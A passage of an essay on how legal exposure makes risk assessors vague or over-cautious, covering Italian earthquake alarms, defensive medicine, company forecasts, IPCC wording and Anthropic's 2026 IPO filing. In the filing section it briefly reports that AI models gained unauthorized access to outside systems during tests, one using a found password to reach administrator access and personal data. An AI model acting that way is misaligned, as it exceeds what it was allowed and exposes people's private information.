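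Franco Gabrielli, then head of the Civil Protection Department, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that if scientists thought the risk was somewhere between zero and 40%, "today they'll tell us it's 40", even if they believed it was closer to zero. She blamed the L'Aquila experts' trial itself more than the verdict.

Maffini was describing the purest form of over-warning, in which a scientist gives an exact number without believing it. Her remark is weak evidence, although it is often the first thing people quote on this subject. Her example was hypothetical, and she named no scientist who had announced 40%. She also spoke for a department that had relayed the warning and then had to explain why thousands of people had spent a winter night outdoors for nothing.

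Stefano Gresta, the president of INGV, agreed that the convictions had made scientists more determined to stick to their results. But he thought the alarm had grown because different levels of government had failed to properly relay the scientists' assessment to one another. The BBC traces the escalation to a single tweet in which a council advised residents to "sleep away from home".

Blitz Quotidiano (2013) reports that INGV alerted the Civil Protection Department after three tremors, the strongest of magnitude 3.3, and the department told the regions. The province of Lucca then told mayors that other tremors "could occur" near Castelnuovo di Garfagnana in the next few hours. Councils went from house to house and used social media, local television and automated phone calls to invite people to consider leaving home. By this account nobody ordered an evacuation, although the BBC says one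 mayor decided to evacuate a town centre.

The province's message was vague. More tremors are likely in any series of tremors, and the mayors had no way to tell whether the chance of a dangerous one was 0.1% or 10%. INGV had been calculating daily earthquake probabilities for internal use since 2009, but the message quoted by Blitz Quotidiano contained no number. Each mayor had to guess how worried the scientists were, knowing that six of the scientists' colleagues had just received prison sentences over a reassurance. "We could not do otherwise," one mayor said. The vague wording may have led the mayors to over-warn. If so, publishing a probability would have done more to prevent the alarm than greater courage among the scientists.

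Fear of another L'Aquila probably influenced the mayors, but officials had raised a much bigger alarm in the same valley long before the L'Aquila earthquake. On 23 January 1985, Giuseppe Zamberletti, the head of civil protection, had 100,000 people leave their homes after the seismologist Enzo Boschi reported that strong shocks were possible. None came. Critics attacked Boschi, who 24 years later was one of the experts at the L'Aquila meeting, and Zamberletti was accused of *procurato allarme*, the Italian offence of raising a false alarm.

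The 1985 case shows that Italian law can also punish a false alarm. Blitz Quotidiano observed in 2013 that such an accusation would be far easier to face than a conviction like those at L'Aquila, which gives officials a reason to raise the alarm. But the same imbalance existed in March 2009, when officials at L'Aquila chose to reassure people. Officials' recent experience may matter more than the penalties written in the law. Those who remembered the embarrassment of 1985 had reason to avoid another false alarm, while those who remembered L'Aquila had reason to avoid false reassurance.

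In January 2017, the Major Risks Commission publicly warned that more large earthquakes were possible in central Italy and raised concerns about the Campotosto dam. The scientists convicted over L'Aquila had been cleared by then. The commission's tone was very different from its reassurance in 2009, but that does not make the statement an over-warning. Central Italy had suffered several destructive earthquakes in the previous five months, and the members may have believed everything they said.

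### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Over-warning can lead people to ignore later alerts. Scolobig, citing a literature review, writes that people who have experienced more false alarms are less likely to respond to the next warning. Arpae, the environmental agency of the Emilia-Romagna region, likewise warns in *Molte allerte nessuna allerta* that repeated false alarms can damage the alert system's credibility and so weaken real alerts. Altamura and colleagues shared this concern, but they counted alerts and did not measure how residents reacted.

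The two regions' records suggest why even a sensible resident of the cautious region might take alerts less seriously. In the high-performing region, about 91% of alerts preceded a real event, so a family that moved its car to higher ground would nearly always be glad it had. In the cautious region, 38% did, so a family that ignored an alert would more often than not come to no harm. It also could not tell which alerts the forecasters privately thought serious.

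A single false alarm may do little damage. Anne Thornley-Bennett of Barga, in the Garfagnana, told the BBC she was sure nobody could predict an earthquake, but she left home on 31 January 2013 because she had young children. She said people had not really minded. At two in the morning the council brought out hundreds of plastic chairs so everyone could sit and chat. People in the valley left their homes that night despite the 1985 alarm, though many of them would have been too young to remember it.

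## Evidence from medicine and company forecasts, where legal exposure varies

Weather forecasters in every Italian region work under the same criminal law, so researchers can't compare their behavior under different laws. American medicine and company reporting offer better tests because doctors' legal exposure differs from state to state, shareholders sue some companies and not others, and Congress and the states have changed the rules on known dates. Doctors and managers also make many judgments, which researchers can count. The most useful finding is that after shareholders sued them, companies forecast their profits less often, used numbers less when they did forecast, and gave wider ranges when they used numbers.

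### Defensive medicine and mammograms

Defensive medicine means tests or treatment that a doctor orders mainly to avoid a lawsuit. Ordering an unnecessary test is closer to over-warning than to vagueness. The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell in American states that limited doctors' liability, and that the patients did not fare noticeably worse. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, nearly all the Pennsylvania doctors questioned, who worked in specialties that attract many lawsuits, said they practised defensively.

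Reading mammograms is more like risk assessment. A radiologist looks at a healthy woman's breast X-ray and decides whether to call her back for more tests. Most of these recalls are false alarms, but a missed cancer can be very expensive. DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging* quotes a statement that failure to detect breast cancer is the leading cause of malpractice suits, and AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls* reports an average payment of $438,000 in mammography cases in 2002.

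Elmore, Taplin and colleagues (2005), in *Does litigation influence medical practice?*, surveyed 124 American radiologists. About half had faced a malpractice claim, and 15% had faced one over a mammogram. Three quarters said they worried about the effect of lawsuits on mammography, and 58.5% said this worry had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended. Neither past claims nor stated fears predicted how often the same radiologists recalled women for further tests.

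Radiologists may overrate how much fear affects them. But if nearly all of them are afraid, there are too few unafraid radiologists to show what difference fear makes. A sample of 124 could also miss a modest effect. At the least, the result is a reason to distrust surveys in which professionals describe how the law has changed their own behaviour, including the survey of Italian earthquake researchers after the L'Aquila verdict.

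Radiologists also misjudged the threat of lawsuits. In 2002 they put their chance of being sued over the next five years at 41%, although only 8% reported a claim in the previous five. In 2006 the figures were 35% and 10%, according to DOTmed. In the expected-cost model described earlier, the assessor acts on the chance of liability she perceives, even if it is wrong. A reform that halved lawsuits might therefore have very little effect if doctors did not notice the change.

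Some of this fear comes from other people's lawsuits. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on caesarean sections, found that hearing about a colleague's case could be enough to cause it. In a 2026 survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, 83% of those with a colleague who had faced a malpractice suit had reconsidered at least one decision because of possible litigation, compared with 54% of the rest. They may not have changed those decisions, and doctors whose colleagues get sued may work in riskier jobs. Still, one prosecution could plausibly affect a whole profession, as many seismologists said the L'Aquila prosecution had.

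The caesarean studies that measured what doctors did or recommended found mixed and mostly modest effects. In one American study in the review, by Cheng and colleagues, clinicians who had faced a lawsuit were more likely to recommend a caesarean than those who had not (17.2% against 11.3%). In another, Dranove and Watanabe found that lawsuits had only a modest effect on the caesarean rates of sued obstetricians and their immediate hospital colleagues.

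All these studies are about what doctors do, and a doctor who orders more biopsies may still write clear reports. Breast radiologists are among the most frequently sued doctors, yet they use a calibrated verbal scale. The American College of Radiology's standard categories tie "probably benign" to a cancer risk of at most 2%, and "highly suggestive of malignancy" to at least 95%. A shared scale may even protect radiologists, because one who follows it can say that she did what a reasonable colleague would have done.

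A study of whether radiologists add more qualifiers to their reports after a lawsuit would still be useful. Each radiologist writes thousands of reports, and later tests show which patients had cancer, so a researcher could compare one radiologist's wording and accuracy before and after a claim. Researchers have made almost exactly this comparison for company managers.

### The safe harbour for company forecasts

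American companies do not have to forecast their profits, but many do because investors want to know. If a forecast is too high and the share price falls, shareholders may sue, claiming that the managers misled them. Many companies avoided making forecasts for this reason, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress* (1996).

Congress tried to make forecasting less legally risky with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which took effect on 22 December 1995. The Act created a safe harbour, a legal protection for "forward-looking" statements such as profit projections and plans. The main condition, as the securities lawyer Bruce Vanyo explained in MD+DI's *Litigation Reform Opens Door to Freer Investor Information*, is that a company must accompany its prediction with "meaningful cautionary statements" about why the prediction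 might fail. If it does, it is immune from liability for a failed prediction. Even without these caveats, shareholders have to prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false.

Vanyo expected companies to talk about the future much more. After the Act's first year, staff at the SEC, the American stock market regulator, reported that companies still seemed reluctant. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, counted forecasts at 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that the staff had been too pessimistic, at least about those industries. More of the companies forecast their earnings or sales after the Act, and the average number of forecasts also rose.

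The totals were small. An earlier version of the study, described in a Newswise press release, covered 547 companies that made 1,178 forecasts in 1994 and 1996, or about one per company per year. Differences between the two years could also have other causes. Technology shares were booming in 1996, and managers with good news had more reason to share it. Five years after the Act, *Safe Harbor 2001 Scorecard* (2002), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, found that companies were still reluctant to give detailed forecasts and attributed this largely to the aggressiveness of shareholders' lawyers. The Act's protection probably encouraged some companies to say more, but many seem not to have trusted it.

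### What companies publish after a lawsuit

In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008) compared what companies published before and after they were involved in disclosure-related class actions. The study covered 827 lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2005.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, studied a change in the opposite direction. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue managers in the company's name for harm done to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states passed "universal demand" laws, which require shareholders to ask the board of directors to take legal action before bringing such a suit themselves. Boards usually refuse, since most of their members are typically among the defendants. Bourveau and colleagues compared companies incorporated in states with these laws to companies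 incorporated elsewhere.

| | After shareholders sued (Rogers and Van Buskirk) | After states made derivative suits harder (Bourveau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether companies forecast earnings | Less likely to | More forecasts, by 12% on a logarithmic measure |
| Precision | Fewer forecasts with numbers, and wider ranges | More precise forecasts |
| Other voluntary disclosure | Fewer conference calls about earnings | About 7% more text in annual discussions of results, and 8% more voluntary reports to the regulator |

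The 12% figure understates the change in the number of forecasts, which Bourveau and colleagues put at about 29% for the average company.

The first column contains the best evidence so far that legal exposure can make forecasters less precise. A company that used to predict earnings of "$1.00 to $1.10 a share" might switch to "$0.90 to $1.20", or say only that it expects a better year. Rogers and Van Buskirk found no sign that managers had become worse at forecasting, since the forecasts they did make were about as accurate as before. Investors knew less, and earnings announcements surprised them more. The companies became more guarded even though the safe harbour was already in force.

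A wider range can also be an honest correction. If managers' ranges were too narrow before the lawsuit, widening them would improve the forecasts. Checking how often actual earnings fell inside the old and new ranges would help to distinguish correction from fear of liability. Correction does not so easily explain why companies stopped giving numbers at all.

Companies that get sued are also unusual, because most have just had bad news and may find the next year harder to discuss. Rogers and Van Buskirk tried to allow for this by taking account of changes of chief executive, investors' demand for information and general trends in disclosure. Lowry (2009), in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, accepted that disclosure had become rarer and less precise, but questioned Rogers and Van Buskirk's conclusion that managers had come to believe disclosure gets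 them sued.

The state laws should have provided a cleaner test, because they applied to companies whether or not they had done anything wrong. Disclosure began to rise only once the laws took effect, and the rise was concentrated among companies that had been likely targets for lawsuits and those in unpredictable industries, where an honest forecast can easily look misleading a year later. But the forecast data begin in 1998, so the result for forecasts depends on the last five states to pass such a law.

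The approach also depends on the laws having reduced lawsuits. Bourveau and colleagues relied on Appel's earlier finding that derivative suits fell by a third. Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022), in *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, found that the laws made no meaningful difference to filings from 1996 to 2015, and found no evidence of any effect on voluntary disclosure. If they are right, the second column of the table describes a change that either did not happen or had nothing to do with legal exposure. It would be unwise to rely on the 12% figure or the improvement in precision until somebody explains why the two teams got such different results.

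### Why lower legal exposure might reduce disclosure

Joel Houston and colleagues reported in 2019 that companies issued fewer forecasts when a court ruling reduced their litigation risk and more when a ruling increased it, the opposite of what Bourveau and colleagues found. The change was mainly in how often companies forecast bad news.

This makes sense if an early warning is the safest thing to publish. Suppose managers learn that profits have collapsed and that the news will lower the share price by $10. Investors buy a million shares a day. If the managers wait 30 days, investors will have bought 30 million shares and can claim they overpaid by $300 million. If the managers announce the news after five days, the claim is $50 million. The example ignores buyers who sell again before the announcement, but it shows why a manager afraid of being sued might publish bad news quickly. Bourveau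 and colleagues trace this argument to a 1994 work by Douglas Skinner and list later studies that found early disclosure of bad news reduces litigation risk.

Optimistic forecasts, by contrast, increase legal exposure, because shareholders can quote them in court if the profits never arrive. Legal exposure should therefore produce more warnings and fewer optimistic forecasts, and the total number of forecasts could rise or fall. Bourveau and colleagues looked for this asymmetry but found that forecasts of good and bad news rose by similar amounts after the state laws.

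The studies also measure different kinds of exposure. Rogers and Van Buskirk studied managers who had lived through a lawsuit, while the research on laws and rulings covers companies that mostly had not. A manager may publish early warnings believing they prevent lawsuits, then stop once shareholders sue anyway. The types of lawsuit differ too. A class action usually seeks money for investors who bought or sold at the wrong price, while a derivative suit accuses managers of harming the company. Insurance covers much of what managers might have to pay in a derivative suit, unless they were dishonest, but it cannot restore a damaged reputation.

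Tone matters separately from precision. *Use of optimistic language in public disclosure statements* (2012), an article on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, describes a study by Rogers, Van Buskirk and Sarah Zechman. They found that companies facing shareholder lawsuits had generally used more optimistic language than companies that were not, and suggested that managing tone could be "a straightforward means of reducing litigation risk". The optimistic companies may instead have been sued because they suffered larger declines. Still, the finding is consistent with the L'Aquila case, where the one conviction that stood was for confident reassurance. A phrase such as "an excellent year ahead" draws readers' attention away from possible harm, as "unlikely" does in a hazard forecast.

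Managers can also obscure bad news without wording it vaguely. Furchtgott and Partnoy, in *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, studied more than 1,600 American companies between 2003 and 2009 and found that some managers released bad news together with other announcements. Some appeared to be adapting to a 2005 Supreme Court decision that made shareholders prove what had caused their losses. If a company corrects its accounts, replaces its finance director and cuts its forecast on the same afternoon, shareholders will struggle to show which announcement moved the share price. Every number in those announcements could be exact, so a researcher who looked only for vague wording would miss the tactic.

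### How a safe harbour rewards standard caveats

A company that wants the full protection of the 1995 Act has to publish caveats. If it forecasts earnings of $1.05 a share and adds a page of reasons why that might not happen, it is better protected from lawsuits than a company that publishes the same figure alone. The law therefore encourages statements that are both precise and heavily hedged. Anyone who counted the qualifiers would conclude that managers had become more evasive, even if they were publishing more numbers than before.

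Lawyers have good reasons to include every risk they can think of, even though the condition that caveats be "meaningful" is supposed to keep out empty ones. Adding a paragraph takes almost no effort, leaving one out could lose the case, and wording that a court has already accepted is safer than something new. Readers have to find the two or three doubts that the managers actually have among dozens that the lawyers added. A seismologist under a similar rule could safely publish "about 1%", but residents might have to read past several paragraphs on the limits of earthquake science to find it.

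The Act's safe harbour excludes forward-looking statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. A company going public therefore has less reason to make forecasts. It still has good reason to list its risks, because investors in an offering can sue if the prospectus, the document describing the company to buyers, leaves out an important fact.

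### How Anthropic described catastrophic risk to investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed for an initial public offering with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its risk factors section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints in full the filing's sentence about catastrophe. In it, Anthropic writes that "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI systems could, without appropriate safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponize them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic does not give its own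 estimate of the risk in that sentence.

This statement is vague. It would be true whether the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million or one in two, and even if the concerns were baseless, because it requires only that people have them.

People at Anthropic have been more specific outside the filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September 2026, weeks before the public filing, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same estimate as the odds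 of human extinction. Amodei's figure, as Nolan reports it, has no time limit, so it is incomplete as a probability. Even so, both men's figures rule out a chance as low as one in a million, which the sentence in the filing does not.

The insiders' numbers do not explain why the published phrase was vague, just as they did not for Sherman Kent's "serious possibility". Anthropic's lawyers may have thought a number too risky. But the filing has to represent the whole company, whose employees presumably disagree about the odds, so the company may have no estimate to print. Lawyers also write nearly all risk factors without probabilities, including those about ordinary matters such as losing key staff. Whatever legal exposure the two men had, it did not stop either of them from giving a figure in public.

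Legal exposure may also partly explain why the filing includes the warning. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their risks, and Anthropic's staff had been talking about this one for years. Omitting it would have looked much worse in court than including it. Disclosure law can therefore make a company mention a danger without giving it any reason to say how large the danger is.

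Anthropic was far more specific about past events. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one had used a password it found to gain administrator access and had seen someone's personal information. It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A court can easily check a known incident, and a company that concealed one would have little defence, but nobody could show in the same way that a company had concealed the correct probability of extinction.

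The law does not fully determine how much a company says. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, made the same kind of offering under the same rules and used about 38 pages for its risk factors. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic used 93. Anthropic presents its concern for safety as a reason to buy its products and shares, so it had a commercial motive to describe the dangers at length.

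The warnings are written for investors, who might lose money. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company told the public little about the risks to everyone else. That is roughly what one would expect, since the law requires the filing for investors' benefit.

### What carries over to public scientific panels

People who have been through a lawsuit give fewer and less precise numbers, though they can forecast just as well as before. This is the finding most likely to apply to scientists. Panel members, like managers, can often legally decline to give a number. If the results from the state laws are right, the effect should also be larger where the future is hard to predict, and most catastrophes are harder to predict than quarterly profits.

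The medical evidence suggests that the actual legal risk is a poor predictor of how much people fear it. Scientists who advise a government may never have met anyone prosecuted for giving such advice, but most have probably heard of the L'Aquila prosecutions. Even if a panel's lawyers calculated that the legal risk was tiny, they might not persuade the members to publish a figure.

Lawsuits against companies are much easier to bring than lawsuits over disaster warnings. American courts generally let investors presume that the share price reflected a company's public statements, so investors need not prove that they read them. In the L'Aquila case, the judges had to work out why each victim had stayed indoors. Financial losses are also easier to calculate than the loss of a life, and share prices fall every day, so investors have more occasions to sue. The actual chance that a panel is held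 liable for a published estimate may therefore be well below a company's, although the worst penalty for the panel can be much heavier.

Managers also have stronger reasons than scientific advisers to mislead people. Their pay often depends on the share price, and the threat of a lawsuit helps keep them from inflating it. Legal protection that makes managers talk more freely could also let them exaggerate, which is presumably why Congress did not protect forecasts that managers know to be false. A scientist who advises a government usually earns nothing extra if the public believes a wrong number. Legal exposure may therefore do less good on a scientific panel than in a company, though it could still discourage carelessness.

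Evidence from defensive medicine probably overstates how readily scientists would raise a false alarm, because doctors have different incentives. Patients and insurers pay for an unnecessary biopsy, and the clinic that performs it may earn money. A scientific panel that warns too much gets no such income and may annoy the ministry that appointed it.

The hardest difference to get around is how quickly people can build a track record. Managers can do so every quarter and radiologists with every patient, but a panel that published a yearly probability of an AI catastrophe could go decades without a track record.

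## Other reasons why official risk statements are vague

Intelligence analysts and the scientists who write for the IPCC both hedge heavily and sometimes leave out numbers they could have given. Yet the analysts rarely have to worry about lawsuits over their estimates. The IPCC scientists work in large teams and mostly describe the coming decades, so a flood victim could hardly show that one author's sentence had caused the damage. If fear of the courts were the main cause of vagueness, both groups should write more plainly than assessors who could go to prison.

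### Scientific restraint

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", demanding stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a familiar one. They attribute this more to the values of the profession than to outside pressure. Scientists prize restraint and detachment, and distrust colleagues who seem excitable.

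Brysse and colleagues draw part of their evidence from comparing old forecasts with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. The panel's first report, in 1990, had overestimated the rise in both sea level and temperature. Brysse and colleagues conclude that the projections in later reports were either about right or too low.

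The record on sea level now looks less one-sided. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 cm over thirty years, and the actual rise was 9 cm. The match was partly luck, because the panel underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm but, according to *Sea levels are rising as predicted*, also overestimated how much the warming water would expand.

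A forecast can also be too low because the models lack something, so stronger evidence of deliberate caution would be that scientists privately expected worse than they published. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". He thought they were protecting their credibility, because people stop listening to anyone who raises too many false alarms. Sherman Kent found the same kind of gap between private and published estimates among intelligence analysts, though Shanklin's account is only one man's recollection.

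Ridicule over a false alarm made NASA quieter, without a lawsuit. In February 1992 its scientists warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of spreading panic for ideological reasons, and a spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

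Brysse and colleagues also looked at a dispute in which no industry or government had a stake, since political attacks might explain scientists' caution in the other cases. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote in 1982 that a colleague who was offered a catastrophic explanation would probably prefer a different one that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Explaining an ancient extinction is very different from warning the public, but the example suggests that scientists can dislike dramatic conclusions even when nobody outside the field has a stake in them.

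In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) calls the evidence for this theory "weak tea". He thinks the errors cited to support it mostly reflect scientists' preference for things they can calculate. He adds that some scientists readily make dramatic predictions, such as the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice, a prediction he criticized for having no physical basis. A reader named Stefan replied under the post that such scientists are exceptions, and that anyone who takes a bold position risks ridicule from colleagues.

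If scientists do prefer less drama, they will understate a danger to avoid looking hysterical. An Italian weather forecaster who worries about being prosecuted over a missed event has reason to overstate it, so an understated risk is poor evidence of legal fear. Someone who feels both pressures might say that a danger "cannot be excluded", which neither colleagues nor prosecutors can easily call false.

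### What counts of IPCC wording measure

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted 3,191 calibrated terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science of climate change. In the summary for policymakers, 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", and 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower. The most certain categories made up at most 8% of the terms in any part of the report. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how overwhelmingly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

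The count makes the IPCC look less certain than it is, and the researchers who made the count describe most of the reasons. IPCC authors may state their best-established findings as plain facts, without a calibrated term, so the count misses them. The IPCC can also be certain of an effect but less certain how much each cause contributes. For example, it states as a fact that the Earth has been absorbing extra energy since the Industrial Revolution, then rates its confidence in the contribution of each gas and particle separately. Most of those ratings are medium or low.

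The wording also depends on which range a team chooses to publish. Suppose a team thinks there is a two-thirds chance that warming will be between 2°C and 4°C, and a 90% chance that it will be between 1.5°C and 5°C. It will write "likely" if it publishes the narrow range and "very likely" if it publishes the wide one, though its knowledge is the same in both cases. IPCC authors usually publish the "likely" range, which greatly increases the count of middling terms.

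Herrando-Pérez and colleagues also suspect that attacks from climate sceptics have made the panel more cautious, but their count cannot test this. Showing that the panel was too cautious would require checking whether findings it rated "likely" turned out to be true much more often than the word implies.

Newer evidence suggests that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers tend to stress the more severe end of the ranges in its technical summaries. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) reports this pattern after using language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the technical summaries, the summaries for policymakers and newspapers. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, puts the shift at 4% to 13% of the maximum possible on the scale used, and says the summaries for policymakers also dropped some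 of the calibrated terms.

This does not necessarily refute the theory of least drama, though Pielke thinks it does, because Galiani and colleagues compared one text with another, while Brysse and colleagues compared forecasts with events. If a technical summary projects a sea-level rise of 20–60 cm, the policymakers' summary stresses the 60, and the sea then rises by 80 cm, both studies could be right. Still, it is hard to believe that IPCC authors avoid drama at every stage if their most widely read pages emphasize the worse outcomes.

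### How a group loses a number

Disagreement within a group can keep a number out of its statement even if no member is timid. Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 1–4%, 3–8% and 10–20%. No figure falls in all three ranges. They can publish "1–20%", which none of them believes, or leave the number out. They can also agree on a phrase such as "a real possibility", which each can take to mean their own estimate, as the members of Kent's board did with "serious possibility".

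At the IPCC, governments also have to agree on the wording. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck 2022) describes how delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line while its authors defend it from a podium. If a few countries object to a sentence, they and the authors try to settle the disagreement in the corridor. If many object, it goes to a formal side group. When no compromise is possible, the rules allow a footnote recording the disagreement, but delegates dislike being named and sometimes agree to delete the passage instead.

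The panel's April 2007 meeting in Brussels shows how a probability can disappear this way. The draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate change was affecting many natural systems. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007), China, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to reduce this to "high confidence". The authors refused, arguing that several independent lines of evidence, each deserving high confidence alone, deserved more when they agreed. They asked the meeting to record a formal protest.

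At the end of the meeting, the United States suggested deleting the confidence level. Japan proposed a footnote giving the authors' view, which the authors strongly supported, but the final text included neither a confidence level nor the footnote. An Associated Press journalist who watched the last hours reported in Fox News' *Scientists* that the two sides had been arguing over whether to claim more than 90% confidence or 80%, so both thought the statement was probably true.

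DeSmog prints the draft sentence beside the edited one, which says that observational evidence "shows" the effect. The edited version is less hedged, so someone counting hedges would score it as an improvement, but it gives less information about how sure the authors were.

The draft's "hundreds of millions" of potential flood victims also became "many millions", and a reference to as many as 120 million people at risk of hunger was removed. Martin Parry, who co-chaired the meeting, acknowledged that some parts were cut because time had run out. The technical summary, which diplomats do not edit, still said warming could add 140 million to 1 billion people to the world's hungry in 2080. As with Italy's earthquake forecasts, the number existed, but not where most people would look for it.

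Such cuts are not typical of the changes that governments prompt. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) found that eight summaries grew by 17–53% during review and approval. The paper also classified 886 changes to one 2014 summary. The summary's authors had made 598 of these before the meeting, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. Only about 5% of the purposes assigned to the changes concerned how strongly to qualify a finding.

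Politically sensitive material fared worse. In another 2014 summary, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and three figures showing emissions by region or income group were removed. Two of the study's authors, Mastrandrea and Field, had also written the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, so they were studying a process they had helped to run. The study's comparison also starts from the draft sent to governments, so it misses anything the summary's writers had already left out because they expected objections, which De Pryck says can happen.

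Governments may influence reports without threatening anyone. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, found that IPCC authors were more likely to accept comments on a draft from the government of the country where they worked. Authors employed directly by governments did not show this preference, so Crippa and Bayer attribute the favouritism to academics' hopes of appointments and research funding. However, their experiment with IPCC authors found no such preference. They suggest that authors are less willing to favour a government when they must decide alone and cannot cite the underlying report as justification.

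De Pryck notes that campaigners have begun to use the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. A government that expects to be sued therefore has a legal reason to weaken a sentence, even if the scientists who wrote it have none. There is no sign that this motivated the objections in 2007.

### Why intelligence analysts avoid numbers

Sherman Kent divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", who wanted to state odds, and "poets", who thought that nobody could be so precise about human affairs. The poets reasonably worried that a reader who saw "63%" might assume somebody had calculated it, when it was only an analyst's intuitive estimate.

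The extra digits in a forecast can carry real information, even about world politics, contrary to the poets' view that they mean nothing. Friedman and colleagues tested this with nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, work that Friedman also discusses in *War and Chance*. When they replaced the numbers with the midpoints of wider categories, including the ones that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

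A little arithmetic shows why rounding is especially harmful for rare events. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, the expected squared error is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states q, her expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If the true chance is 1% and she says so, her expected error is 0.0099. If an editor changes "1%" to "very unlikely", and readers take the midpoint of the IPCC's 0–10% band, q becomes 5% and the error rises by 16%, to 0.0115. "Very unlikely" also covers a true chance of 0.1%, a tenth as large, but there the same edit more than triples the error.

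Analysts can also be too cautious when they use numbers. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The analysts were very good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, but they stated their conclusions with less confidence than their record justified. They were most underconfident about the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers. Fear of embarrassment over an important mistake could explain this, though important questions may also feel harder.

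Some risk assessors are too cautious, but the security officials in Friedman's 2025 study were badly overconfident. An official who writes "probable" instead of "90%" may therefore be closer to the truth by accident. But researchers could discover both errors because the estimates were recorded as numbers.

### The caveat on Japan's 2002 forecast

Officials sometimes add a hedge that the scientists did not want. In July 2002 Japan's Earthquake Research Committee estimated a roughly 20% chance of a major tsunami earthquake within thirty years somewhere along the ocean trench off the country's north-east coast, including off Fukushima. The published assessment included a warning that records of past earthquakes were limited, that the figures contained errors and that disaster planners should take this into account.

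Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who had led the work, testified in 2018 that the Cabinet Office had pressed for the caveat and that he had objected. He was speaking at the criminal trial of three former executives of TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. His testimony is better evidence that the office asked for the caveat than of why it did. The Cabinet Office coordinates disaster planning, and acting on the forecast would have meant building expensive defences along hundreds of kilometres of coast. Shimazaki has blamed interests connected with nuclear power. Cost and politics are more plausible motives than fear that the forecasters would be sued, but neither is proven.

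The caveat was accurate, and the 20% stayed in the document, so the forecast was hedged but not vague. The Tokyo District Court acquitted the three executives in 2019, partly because it did not consider the forecast reliable enough to have obliged them to shut the plant down before the 2011 tsunami. Whether or not the caveat influenced that judgment, doubts about the forecast helped the executives who had failed to act on it. A hedge can therefore reduce the legal risk for those who receive a warning as well as those who write it.

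### When nobody has a number to give

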